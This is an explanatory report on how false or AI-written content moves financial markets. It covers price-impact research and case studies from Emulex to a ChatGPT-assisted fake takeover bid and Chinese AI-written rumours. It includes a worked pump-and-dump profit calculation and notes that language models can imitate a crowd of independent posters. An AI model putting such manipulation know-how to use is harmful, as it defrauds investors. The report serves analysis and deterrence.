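# AI-Written Content That Moves Financial Markets, and How to Deter Its Abuse

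## How can a piece of writing move a price, and how does anyone profit from it?

Market-moving content is text, images or audio that prompts enough trading, by people or programs, to change a price. Most of it is honest, such as a company's quarterly results, a central bank's statement or a newspaper report of a factory fire. Some of it is false, and people have spread false news for profit for about as long as exchanges have existed. *Market Manipulation* (Baum, 2012) dates the first British judgment against the practice to 1814.

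Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made writing nearly free. How much that helps a manipulator depends on whether readers believe the story and act on it, and whether the manipulator can sell before the price falls back.

### From a text to a price

An exchange keeps a running list of offers to buy and sell shares. Someone who wants shares at once takes the cheapest on offer, and when those run out, the next buyer pays more. When news convinces readers that a company's shares are worth more than their current price, they buy, pushing the price up until the shares no longer look cheap. If the news is strong enough, sellers also withdraw their offers and post higher ones, so the price can jump with hardly any trading.

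Nothing in this process checks whether the news is true. Buying raises the price whatever the buyer's reasons, and researchers have measured by how much. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of records covering every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. On average, they found, a large order moves the price by

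price change ≈ 0.84 × σ × √(Q / V)

where Q is the size of the order, V is the number of shares that normally trade in a day, and σ is the daily volatility, roughly the size of an ordinary day's price movement. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also draws on Tokyo data, offers evidence that the pattern is mechanical: it comes from the way a market absorbs orders, and needs no special knowledge on the buyer's part.

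The formula shows why liquidity, which is how much of an asset people can trade without moving its price much, matters so much. Suppose a story prompts readers to buy $50,000 of shares in a small company where $200,000 changes hands daily and volatility is 5%. The price would rise by 2.1%. The same purchase in a large company with $500 million of daily trading and 2% volatility would raise the price by less than 0.02%. Sato and Kanazawa studied only actively traded shares, so the small-company figure is an extrapolation. But *Microcap Stock Basics*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also warns that a trade of any size can have a large percentage impact on the price of very small companies' shares.

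### Profiting from a rise or a fall

To profit from a rise, a trader buys shares and sells them later at a higher price. To profit from a fall, a trader sells short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. Most short selling is legal. The SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* gives the example of an investor who borrows and sells a share at $60, buys it back at $40 and keeps the $20 difference, less costs. If the share rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

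Information-based manipulation means spreading false or misleading information and profiting from the price change it causes. It has two main forms. In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys an asset, promotes it with misleading claims, and sells once the price has risen. In a short-and-distort, the manipulator bets that a company's share price will fall, then spreads misleading bad news about the company. The Swiss exchange operator SIX calls spreading false news a bull raid if it is meant to raise the price and a bear raid if it is meant to lower it.

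Deceptive trading is different because it misleads people through the orders themselves. A trader who "spoofs" places orders intending to cancel them, so that others see demand that does not exist. Putniņš (2019), in *An Overview of Market Manipulation*, counts spoofing among the recent forms of manipulation and pump-and-dump among the classical ones. In a wash sale, one person is both buyer and seller, to make a share look actively traded. Baum adds a category for tampering with the company itself, for instance by sabotaging a factory, and separates all of these from insider dealing, where the trader exploits real information that others lack without distorting anything.

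Real schemes often combine deceptive trading with false information. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) covers 142 cases that the SEC brought between 1990 and 2001. About 40% involved wash trades or accounts in other people's names, often alongside false press releases and rumours.

### An example with round numbers

Suppose someone has bought 100,000 shares in a small company for $200,000, at an average price of $2.00. On a normal day, 100,000 of the company's shares are traded. A false story about a large contract then attracts a rush of buyers, and the price rises by half to $3.00. The holder now has a paper profit of $100,000.

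The holder can't collect all of it, because selling pushes the price down. Suppose the story raises the day's trading to 400,000 shares and its volatility to 20%. The holder's shares are a quarter of that volume, and the square root of a quarter is a half, so selling them lowers the price by 0.84 × 20% × ½, or 8.4%. The price drops about 25 cents, to $2.75 for the last shares. It falls fastest at the start of the sale, so the average share sells about two thirds of the way down, at roughly $2.83. The holder takes in $283,000 and makes a profit of $83,000 before fees. When the contract turns out not to exist and the price returns to $2.00, the people who bought near the top lose money.

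Without the story, the trade loses money. On an ordinary day, with volatility of 5%, selling 100,000 shares would drive the price down by 4.2%, and the holder would get back about $5,600 less than the stake. Manipulators push the price up as they buy and down as they sell, which Aggarwal and Wu call the unraveling problem. A false story gets around this by bringing in other buyers. In the SEC cases, prices were higher when manipulators sold than when they bought. In Aggarwal and Wu's model, having more traders hunting for information can even make manipulation easier, because they compete with one another for the shares that the manipulator wants to sell.

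The example also explains why small companies are the usual targets. A $200,000 stake in a giant company is easy to sell, but a story would have to prompt an enormous amount of buying to move the price, and many analysts would be checking it. Far less buying would move a small company's price, and there is little public information to check the claim against. Nearly half of Aggarwal and Wu's cases took place in over-the-counter markets, where shares trade outside the main exchanges, and only about 17% took place on the three biggest US markets. More than half of the shares were penny stocks. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner's *Fake News* found that fabricated articles temporarily moved the prices of small firms but had no impact on large ones.

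Company size matters, but so does how much investors can learn about the company. Only two of the 142 cases involved Nasdaq's market for small companies. Aggarwal and Wu credit its disclosure rules, which resembled those of Nasdaq's main market. Austin Moss, who co-wrote a study of 125,475 crowdsourced financial articles, similarly says in CU Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* that people who write fake news pick firms that are hard to understand. Even exchange-listed shares can be targets. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's own regulator, warns that recent schemes have targeted listed shares that trade thinly at $5 or less, with scammers using text messages and fake investment clubs to persuade investors.

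Manipulators pushed prices up in 84.5% of the SEC cases and down in fewer than 1%. Aggarwal and Wu attribute this to restrictions on short selling. Their sample includes only people the SEC pursued, so it may understate how common short-and-distort schemes are, because their authors are anonymous and their short positions are hard to trace.

### Four kinds of content

The texts that move prices differ in where the deception sits, and the difference matters later for the law and for detection.

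- A false fact is a checkable claim that is untrue, such as an invented contract or an invented fraud.
- A forged or impersonated source attaches a claim to someone whom readers already trust. FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, an alert issued jointly with the SEC and state regulators, gives the example of a faked video in which a chief executive announces false news.
- A slanted opinion by someone with a hidden position may contain no false statement at all. Baum's example is the financial journalist who buys a share, publishes an unfounded recommendation and sells into the rise, a practice known as scalping. Anonymous attacks on companies often work this way too, through "murky opinions rather than express factual claims", in the words of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018).
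- A sincere text can move prices by accident. Its author believes it, or meant it as speculation, and has no trade riding on the result.

Some false stories don't count as information-based manipulation because nobody profits from the price change, though they can move the market just as far. Moss notes that some people write fake financial news for clicks, for ideological reasons, or because they enjoy trolling investors.

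### Why anyone believes an interested source

Traders know that people who recommend shares often own them, which raises the question of why a recommendation would move the price. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, built the model that later work on this question starts from. In it, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, with even odds, so it trades at about 50 cents. One person receives private information that is usually but not always right, and makes a public announcement. If readers are sure that this person cares only about profit and will never speak again, they learn nothing from the announcement, because the announcer would say whatever moved the price. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, gives two ways a lone announcer can still be believed. Either there is a real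 chance that the announcer is honest, which lets a liar be believed too, or the announcer expects to speak again and has a reputation to protect.

An adviser who lies repeatedly loses the power to move prices, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose readers think it 90% likely that an adviser is honest. An honest adviser is right 80% of the time, and a dishonest one always reports the opposite of what the information suggests. A "buy" then raises the chance that the share is worth $1 to 74%, and the price to 74 cents. If the share proves worthless, readers lower their trust to 69%, and the next "buy" raises the price only to 62 cents. After a second miss, trust falls to 36%, and a "buy" no longer raises the price.

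But it does so slowly, because honest advisers also make mistakes. If they never did, one false call would expose the liar. With these numbers, a single correct call after the first miss brings trust back to 90%. Benabou and Laroque's central result is that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without readers ever fully finding them out, because private information is noisy.

An author can even profit without lying. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an investor with good information but little money, who buys what she can and then spreads a true but vague tip. Suppose a share trades at $100 and she knows it is worth $105. Her followers hear only that the news is good, not how good, and push the price to $110. She sells at that price, profiting first from her information and again from the mistake her vagueness caused. Her followers also gain on average, at the expense of people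 who traded for unrelated reasons, so it makes sense for them to keep listening.

Investors sometimes find a rumour credible even when its source is anonymous. *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors* (Schmidt, 2025) explains this by how long the source plans to hold the shares. A short-term holder wants the price to move soon, and a true rumour does that best because later news will back it up. A long-term holder gains more from lying, since the price will predictably reverse and the holder can trade on the reversal. Schmidt found that takeover rumours came true more often when a company's institutional owners traded frequently, which fits the theory.

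Readers may also believe a claim because many people make it. Klumpp shows that when many informed traders speak independently, each has reason to be truthful about whether the news is good or bad, because no single trader can shift the price much. Readers are then right to trust the crowd. But a single author posting under many names would gain the same credibility without the independence that justifies it, and language models are well suited to imitating a crowd in this way.

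A manipulator with a ruined reputation can also start again under a new name. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies and found that share prices fell and then sharply recovered. He argues that the authors persist because they can switch identities without being held accountable. Block (2022), a short seller, disputes both the data and the conclusion, and argues that Mitts's own figures show that investors largely believed the articles. They disagree about how common the abuse is, but the incentive to change names follows from the theory even if Block is right.

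A liar who changes names still suffers when readers lose trust in rumours generally. *On the Profitability of Rumors* (Gelsomini, 2024) adds people who post at random to Van Bommel's model. Let q be the chance that an informed author is present, and r the chance that a random poster is present when the informed author is not. If the two never post together, a rumour moves the price by a fraction q / (q + (1 − q)r) of what it would if everyone knew it to be informed. With q at 50% and r at 20%, that is 83%. With q at 5% and r at 90%, it is under 6%, and trading costs can wipe out the profit. Gelsomini's informed author tells the truth, but a liar who relies on the same readers faces the same discount. Text that is easy to produce can therefore hurt a manipulator as well as help, because readers who see a flood of it learn to ignore rumours.

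Investors may ignore honest news as well. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, studied what happened after the SEC revealed that paid promoters had planted fraudulent articles on investment websites. Small investors traded less on all the news those sites carried, including legitimate articles, and trading volume for small firms fell by 23.5%.

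## How far have false stories moved prices, and for how long?

In 2000 a forged press release cut one company's share price by more than half in 16 minutes, and the price recovered the same day. In 2018 a false report knocked 39% off another company's shares, which took more than two years to recover. People wrote both without generative AI, so cases like these give a baseline for judging what AI adds. How long the damage lasts seems to depend mostly on how quickly someone can prove the story false.

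### Emulex, 2000

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, was losing $97,000 on shares of Emulex, a Californian technology company. He had sold 3,000 shares short at an average of $80, and the price had since passed $113. According to the SEC's complaint (2000), he sent a forged Emulex press release to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had recently worked. In it, Emulex appeared to announce that its chief executive had resigned, that it would restate its earnings as a loss, and that the SEC was investigating its accounts.

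Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 a.m. on August 25, but Emulex's share price collapsed only after a news service ran a headline about the release at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares traded and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00. Nasdaq then learned from Emulex that the release was false and halted trading. Trading resumed later that day, and the price rebounded to close at $105.75, slightly above its level before the headline.

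Jakob closed his short position during the fall for a gain of about $54,000, then bought 3,500 shares while they were cheap and sold them three days later for a further gain of $186,000. The FBI arrested him within a week. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) adds that a civil court made him pay a penalty of $102,642 and hand over about $353,000 to cover his gains, the losses he had avoided and interest.

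The SEC put the fall in Emulex's market value at $2.2 billion. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so a $61 fall in the price implies roughly 36 million shares. Only 2.3 million of them changed hands during the fall. If all of those had sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have lost $140 million. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million, or 5% of the fall in market value. The buyers in those trades gained when the price recovered, and Jakob made only a small part of those gains. Shareholders who did nothing ended the day about where they had been before the false story appeared.

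Some press coverage made the fall sound larger and longer. The Register (2000) reported that the shares plunged 62% "in one day", wiping out $2.5 billion. Those numbers fit a fall from the earlier price of $113 to the $43 low, but the shares closed only about 6% below $113.

### The SEC's account and the tariff pause

On January 9, 2024, hijackers used the SEC's account on X to announce falsely, in the name of its chair, Gary Gensler, that the agency had approved the first exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin, which let people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account. Fortune (2025) reported that bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then dropped to around $45,200 after Gensler disowned the post. The drop of nearly 6% was larger than the initial rise, which was less than 3%. The SEC did approve the funds the next day.

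Eric Council Jr. helped hijack the SEC's X account by taking over the phone number linked to it. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, he received about $50,000 for this kind of work. A judge ordered him to forfeit that sum and sentenced him to 14 months in prison. Prosecutors described the plot as an attempt to manipulate bitcoin's price, but they did not name anyone who had traded on the post or give a figure for trading profits.

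The tariff headline of April 7, 2025, moved far more money, though it may not have been a deliberate lie. Shares were falling that morning because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. By 10:11 Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,100 followers, had turned this into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

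Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) describes what happened next. "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim about two minutes later. CNBC aired it, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. Each repetition made the claim look better supported, though nobody had a source for it. The White House denied the report, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost nearly all of its gain.

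It isn't clear that Hammer Capital's X post started the rally. Dow Jones Market Data puts the start of the surge at 10:08, three minutes before the post, and PolitiFact says CNBC's anchors raised the rumour while trying to explain a rally already under way. Whoever runs Hammer Capital told reporters that the information came from "trading desks". The rumour may have gone around privately first, or 10:08 may just be the low point of the morning. No one has publicly identified a trader who planned the episode or profited from it.

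Estimates of the size of the move vary because people measured different things. The Journal reports a rise of nearly 6% from just before the CNBC and Reuters headlines. Fortune (2025) reports that the index rose more than 7%, and Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about 30 minutes. Dow Jones Market Data puts the move at $2.4 trillion over ten minutes, while California Insider quotes a newsletter that claimed a $6 trillion swing. If $2.4 trillion was about 6% of the index, $6 trillion would be about 15%, nearly double the largest percentage in any of these reports. The newsletter presumably added the rise and the fall together.

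The $2.4 trillion was paper value that appeared and mostly vanished within half an hour, and neither it nor the other figures here measure investors' losses. People who bought near the top and sold after the denial lost money, as did short sellers who bought back their shares in a panic. Buyers who held on did better, because two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries other than China.

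### Farmland Partners, 2018

On July 11, 2018, a writer calling himself Rota Fortunae published an article on Seeking Alpha, a website where outside contributors post investment research. He alleged that Farmland Partners, which owns farms and rents them out, had inflated its revenue through loans to tenants with ties to the company and was at risk of insolvency. The company called the claims false, but its shares closed 39% lower. The American Bankruptcy Institute cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the shares took more than two years to recover.

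The author was Quinton Mathews, an investment adviser in Dallas. Before publishing, he bought short-dated put options, according to Institutional Investor's *Stunning Confessions of a Short Seller*. A put option gains value when the share price falls, and a short-dated one expires soon, so Mathews needed the price to fall quickly but did not need it to stay down.

Farmland Partners sued, and Mathews settled in June 2021. He admitted that "many of the key statements" in his report were wrong and agreed to pay the company "a multiple" of his profits, though neither side disclosed the amount (Reuters, *'I regret any harm:' Short seller compensates target in rare move*). Seeking Alpha took his articles down after the admission, nearly three years after the damage (Kiernan-Stone, 2021, *Short Seller Retracts Defamation, Compensates Farmland Partners Multiples of Trading Profits*).

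Shareholders brought a class action against Farmland Partners after the article, and the company did not defeat the suit until 2022. When it announced the win, Farmland Partners (2022) said Mathews had also acknowledged that a hedge fund with a short position had hired him. The company was still suing the fund at the time.

Reuters says the research helped cut the company's market value by as much as $115 million. As with Emulex, this figure counts every share, including those nobody sold. But the price stayed down, so people who needed their money over the next two years had to sell at a lower price. That makes the figure closer to a real loss than Emulex's $2.2 billion. By 2020, though, the price also reflected farm rents, interest rates and the company's legal bills, so the article can't be blamed for the whole two years.

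### What an event study measures

An event study tries to separate the effect of a story from everything else that moves a price. The researcher estimates what the share would have done without the story, usually from the wider market or a group of similar companies. Subtracting that estimate leaves the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share falls 5% on a day when similar shares fall 3%, its abnormal return is −2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for each day after the story. This sum should settle at a new level if the story contained real news, and eventually return to about zero if the story only fooled people.

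One company's result proves little, because small companies' shares often move several percent for no obvious reason, so researchers average over many stories. If a share's unexplained daily movement is typically 5%, averaging 100 unrelated cases reduces the noise to 0.5%. But noise also builds up over time, and over 60 trading days the same 5% grows to about 39% for one share and almost 4% for the average of 100. Event studies can therefore measure a sudden jump much more precisely than a slow drift, which makes the effects of paid promotion harder to measure because it tends to work slowly.

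### Paid articles about small companies

The best sample of false financial articles comes partly from an undercover investigation by Rick Pearson, a regular contributor to Seeking Alpha. He began it after a public relations firm offered to pay him for promotional articles, and he gave what he found to the SEC. Kogan and colleagues combined his evidence with the SEC's to get 171 paid articles by 20 authors about 47 listed companies. They compared these with 334 ordinary articles by the same authors, so that differences in style or reputation would not distort the results. They based expected returns on portfolios of shares with similar size, valuation and recent performance.

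Over the three days after publication, trading volume was about 50% higher for a paid article than for an ordinary one. Prices moved more slowly. For companies as small as the smallest tenth on the New York Stock Exchange, the introduction to the 2019 draft reports an average gain of 8% over six months that became a loss of 2.5% within a year. Later in the draft, the gain peaks at 13% after about 60 days and becomes a 5% loss after a year. Both sets of figures show a slow rise and a complete reversal. Prices of the larger companies in the sample fell from the start.

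Even the gains for small companies are probably larger than an article alone could produce. The SEC tends to pursue dramatic cases, and the companies often issued press releases and official filings in the same week as the articles. Much else can happen during a promotion, as it did at Galena Biopharma, a drug developer. Its shares rose from about $2 to more than $7 between the summer of 2013 and January 2014, while promoters published a series of paid articles. During the rise, Galena raised $32.6 million by selling new shares, and seven insiders then sold more than $16 million of their own shares in under a month. The price fell as news of those sales spread and journalists exposed the promotion. When Galena settled with the SEC in December 2016, the shares were back at $2, a loss of about 70% for anyone who had bought at $7 and held on.

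Paid promotion went well beyond Galena. In a wider action, the SEC charged 27 companies and individuals. Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News* reports that more than 250 of the articles involved falsely stated that nobody had paid the writer.

Other researchers doubt that such articles fool the market. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* also uses Seeking Alpha articles from the SEC's crackdown, but compares them with legitimate ones. It finds that the fake articles drew more attention, yet produced a smaller rise in trading and a weaker price reaction. Advisor Perspectives (2018) describes research that found no statistically significant difference between price reactions to fake articles and to a matched sample of genuine ones, over short or long periods, and concludes that the fakes had no measurable impact on investors. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if a fake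 article moves a price as much as a matched genuine one, readers may have believed it.

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons and partly because some look more closely at the smallest companies. The evidence that false articles attract extra trading is fairly strong, but the evidence that they move prices is weaker and mostly limited to very small companies. Both research teams agree that commenters could not spot the fakes. Kogan and colleagues found that commenters used words like "wrong" less often under fake articles than under genuine ones.

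### Which companies false stories target

To study a larger sample, Kogan and colleagues used software to label articles whose truth nobody had investigated. The software scores writing for signs of deception, such as avoiding "I" and giving few details of time and place. When they tested it on articles they already knew to be honest or fake, only one of the 18 it labelled fake was honest, but it missed 154 of the 171 fakes.

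Liu and Moss (2022), in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, applied the same method to Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018 and labelled 2.5% of them fake. Their results therefore describe articles that read like deception, whether or not anyone has proved them false.

The number of suspect articles peaked the day before a company announced its earnings and returned to its usual level within two days of the announcement. Other articles peaked the day after and stayed common for eight days. Liu and Moss think deceptive authors want the attention that surrounds earnings but prefer to publish before readers have new figures to check. CU Boulder reports that 57% of the fake articles discussed accounting, compared with 88% of the genuine ones, which fits this explanation.

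Companies that issued forecasts more often and wrote more readable annual reports attracted fewer suspect articles, and trading in their shares mostly reacted less to those that appeared. Liu and Moss found much the same when they compared companies with similar amounts of public information, though such companies could still differ in other ways.

Widely followed companies are also at risk. *Strategic bot activity in financial social media (2026)* finds that automated Twitter accounts concentrated on falling shares, especially those that many analysts follow, and that company size made little difference. But the study covers bots in general and does not test whether their posts were false.

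### Why some moves last

| False story | Largest move | Time to reverse | Known profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | −59% | Same day | $241,000 |
| SEC bitcoin post | +3% | Soon after the SEC's denial | None identified |
| Tariff headline | +6% to +8% | About half an hour | None identified |
| Farmland Partners report | −39% | More than two years | Undisclosed |
| Paid articles, smallest companies | +8% to +13% on average | Within a year | Insiders at Galena sold over $16 million of stock |

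In the three fast cases, someone could disprove the story with one statement. Emulex knew whether its chief executive had resigned, the SEC knew whether it had approved the funds, and the White House could speak for the president. The false tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account in 2013 and the forged press release about the French construction company Vinci in 2016 also lost credibility once their supposed sources denied them.

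Farmland Partners also denied the story about it, but a company that had faked its accounts would have issued the same denial. Investors had to wait for better evidence, and Mathews took three years to admit his errors. The paid articles were hard to refute because many made optimistic claims about a company's prospects, which nobody could disprove on the day they were published. Five rows of mostly famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that accusations and forecasts do longer-lasting damage than forged announcements.

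A slow distortion can also cost investors more than a dramatic one, because more people trade before the price corrects. Emulex lost 59% of its market value for a few minutes, but so few shares changed hands that investors lost only about 3% of what the company was worth. If a promotion instead kept a small company's shares 10% too expensive until half of them had changed hands, the buyers would overpay by 5% of the company's value, without any single day's price move large enough to make the news.

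## What market manipulation has AI been used for so far?

People have used generative AI to help forge takeover documents, write false news about a factory, fake a picture of an explosion, and promote shares and crypto tokens. The sums that regulators have established are small. The largest in the cases below is a trading gain of about 85,000 yuan ($12,000), and the articles involved probably had little effect on the price. Only some crypto tokens rose sharply, and AI accounts promoted those openly.

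| Case | What AI supplied | Effect on the price | Known gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bid for Touchstone Exploration, UK | Document templates and guidance | None, as the bid never became public | None |
| False soda ash articles, China, 2023 | The text of 17 articles | Price rose, probably for other reasons | 85,000 yuan |
| False chip-order article, China, 2025 | A rewrite of another person's story | Not established | 174 yuan |
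| False article on market rules, China, 2026 | About 3,000 characters of text | Not established | Undisclosed |
| Pentagon explosion picture, US, 2023 | The picture | Fall of 0.2% to 0.3% for a few minutes | None identified |
| GOAT crypto token, 2024 | The promoter's posts and much of its appeal | Total value passed $1 billion, then fell over 90% | Large paper gains for early holders |

### A forged takeover bid in London

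Christopher Woolcott, a 44-year-old from south-east London, bought shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that he bought almost £70,000 worth between May and November 2024, in his own name and those of his wife and son. He was in debt and had lost money on the shares. A takeover bid usually pushes a share price up towards the offer, so he invented one for £154 million in cash, about twice what the company was worth. He stood to gain around £70,000 if the market believed it.

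Woolcott approached the company as "Simon Jones", of a private equity firm that did not exist. He sent a forged HSBC letter showing £217 million in an account, and another letter from an invented solicitor at a real law firm. He later admitted to investigators that he had been "using ChatGPT for document templates and guidance". He downloaded the logos from Google and improvised the signatures. *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026) describes ChatGPT as producing the bid documents, but Woolcott's admission supports a smaller role, in which it helped with what such letters look like.

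The documents did not persuade Touchstone's executives. Paul Baay, the chief executive, thought the offer "too good to be true" because it was a cash bid at almost double the share price. "Jones" also wrote from an AOL address, claiming that malware had disabled his work account. Baay still agreed to meet the bidder's representative at a London hotel. Woolcott came as "Greg Thomas", faked a Boston accent, said his client was skiing in Switzerland and pressed for the board to announce the bid. He had also joined a Discord chat group for Touchstone investors, where he planned to leak the news.

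The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. Its investigators caught Woolcott without having to recognise AI-written text, using trading reports, phone records, receipts and CCTV. They traced three phone numbers belonging to the invented people to a single handset. Colliander adds that a parking payment put Woolcott's car near the shop where he had posted the documents, and that Baay picked him out at an identity parade.

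Woolcott pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and three of making a false instrument (FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*). On November 10, 2026, a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for two years, so he stays free unless he offends again (FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company*, 2026). He must also do 200 hours of community service and pay about £4,600 in costs.

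Jonathan Larmore, an American property investor, had already made a fake bid without AI, for the office company WeWork in 2023. He put out a press release, and WeWork's shares more than doubled in after-hours trading. Colliander notes that he got five years in prison, although he made no money. Woolcott instead asked the target company to make the announcement for him, and it had every reason to check first. ChatGPT could help him with a letter but could not get the story into a channel that traders trusted. It may have made an amateur confident enough to try, though the reported evidence doesn't settle that.

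### Seventeen articles about soda ash

Sun Zheyuan, a Chengdu resident born in 1997, used AI tools to turn unverified online rumours into articles about a soda ash company in Inner Mongolia, according to Deep News' *Individual Born in 1997 Fined Nearly 500,000 Yuan for Using AI*. Soda ash is a chemical used to make glass, and traders in China can bet on its price through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. On November 28, 2023, Sun posted four similar articles from his account "Dikan" on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, the Chinese search company. They claimed that a boiler failure had stopped the soda ash company's production for at least six months. Two days later he posted 13 more, which claimed that an earthquake had damaged the company's factory.

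AI's contribution here was speed. The 13 earthquake articles went up within 43 minutes, or about one every three and a half minutes. A person could have kept up that pace by lightly rewording a single article, but not by writing 13 separate ones.

The extra copies brought in few readers. By the day after each batch, the 17 articles had a total of 8,794 reads, probably including some people who read twice. Two articles accounted for 3,968 of the reads, while the other 15 averaged about 320 each. Posting many versions seems to have raised the chance that one would find a large audience, with one article in each batch drawing most of the readers.

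Sun traded soda ash futures during the same period and made 85,028.85 yuan after fees. In August 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator confiscated that sum and fined him another 400,000 yuan, nearly five times his gain. Sun had argued that his articles had no real effect on the market and that his profits did not come from them. The regulator rejected both points, as 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) recounts. Investors had asked the company about the stories on a stock exchange website, and others had complained to a regulator's hotline. The regulator treated all his profit from trading during the offence as illegal, but nobody has shown how much of it came from the stories.

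The articles probably didn't move the price of soda ash much. Soda ash futures rose 9.94% that week, according to 蔡, 尤 and 郑 (2023) in *纯碱玻璃市场周报*, a broker's weekly market report, but glass futures rose 10.74%. If glass stands in for the wider market, soda ash had an abnormal return of about −0.8%. Glass isn't a perfect benchmark, because a scare about soda ash could push up the price of glass too. But soda ash also had genuine reasons to rise. Some plants had shut for maintenance, output had fallen 4.6% in a week, and producers' stocks were down 6.3%.

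The rally was also well under way before Sun posted. The main soda ash contract rose 35%, from 1,749 yuan a tonne at the close on October 30 (瑞达研究, *纯碱玻璃产业日报 2023-10-30*) to 2,353 yuan on November 23 (瑞达研究, *纯碱玻璃产业日报 2023-11-23*). On November 23 traders held 762,827 of these contracts, each covering 20 tonnes, so the open positions were worth about 36 billion yuan, or $5 billion. A few thousand reads are unlikely to have moved a market of that size.

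A brief jump might still not show up in weekly prices. Sun posted both batches after the day's trading had closed and finished the second 12 minutes before the evening session opened, so minute-by-minute prices from that session would be the best test. Even those prices could have moved for another reason. On November 29, between the two batches, the exchange announced it would raise the deposit traders must keep against the January contract, first to 15% and then to 20% (SMM, 2023). Higher deposits can move prices by making positions more expensive to hold.

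### False stories written for web traffic

In two other Chinese cases, the writers seem to have cared more about attracting readers than about moving the share price. In August 2025, Feng Pengpeng published an article on the messaging service WeChat falsely claiming that a customer had placed large additional chip orders with a listed company. Ban Keke rewrote the article and published the new version. Ban later argued that an AI tool had generated the text and denied intending to mislead anyone. The Beijing regulator replied that the rewrite had added exaggeration and was more misleading than the original.

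Feng had made 119.83 yuan and Ban 173.70 yuan (about $24). The regulator fined Feng 200,000 yuan and Ban 250,000 yuan. Ban's fine was more than 1,400 times the gain, while Sun's was less than five times the gain. AI mainly saved Ban the effort of a rewrite that a person could have done in an hour or so.

The second case came from Sichuan, where Sun lived. On May 20, 2026, a woman police identified only by the surname Wang posted an article of about 3,000 Chinese characters (roughly 2,000 English words) on the news app Toutiao. She had generated it with a large language model. 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026) reports that the article made misleading predictions about the Chinese stock market and invented changes to stamp duty and the rules on same-day share trading. Police concluded that she wanted income from web traffic. They imposed an administrative penalty, which is less serious than a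 criminal conviction, and the article was taken down.

第一财经's *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026) groups the Wang and Ban cases together as AI-written market rumours. But Wang's case is information-based manipulation only if she had a financial stake in the price, and the police described no trading. Sun left a record of futures trades that investigators could compare with the times of his posts. Someone who earns money from page views needs no brokerage account, so a search for suspicious trades would not find them.

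Chinese authorities regard this as a wider problem. In March 2025 the *Shanghai Securities News* called AI a new tool for misleading investors and manipulating shares, according to Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* (2025). That December, China's internet and securities regulators announced that they had closed or penalised a batch of accounts, some of which had used AI to generate false content, according to Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025). Neither report identifies a share whose price moved.

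### The Pentagon picture and the $500 billion figure

On the morning of May 22, 2023, accounts on Twitter spread a picture of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon. One account had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg News. The local fire department said there had been no explosion. The picture had distorted details typical of AI image generators at the time, and most experts who examined it thought AI had made it. Nobody has publicly identified its creator.

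The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* states that the picture "triggered $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes", and many other articles repeat the figure. Index data from that morning do not support it. The S&P 500 went from 0.02% above its previous close at 10:06 to 0.15% below it at 10:09, and was positive again by 10:11. Other reports put the fall at about 0.3%. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so

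0.17% × $35 trillion ≈ $60 billion

0.3% × $35 trillion ≈ $105 billion

The popular figure of $500 billion is roughly four to eight times too high. A loss that large would have required a 1.4% fall in the value of the 500 largest listed American companies. Counting every listed American company would raise the true figure by only about a quarter. Even the smaller sums were paper losses that were reversed within minutes.

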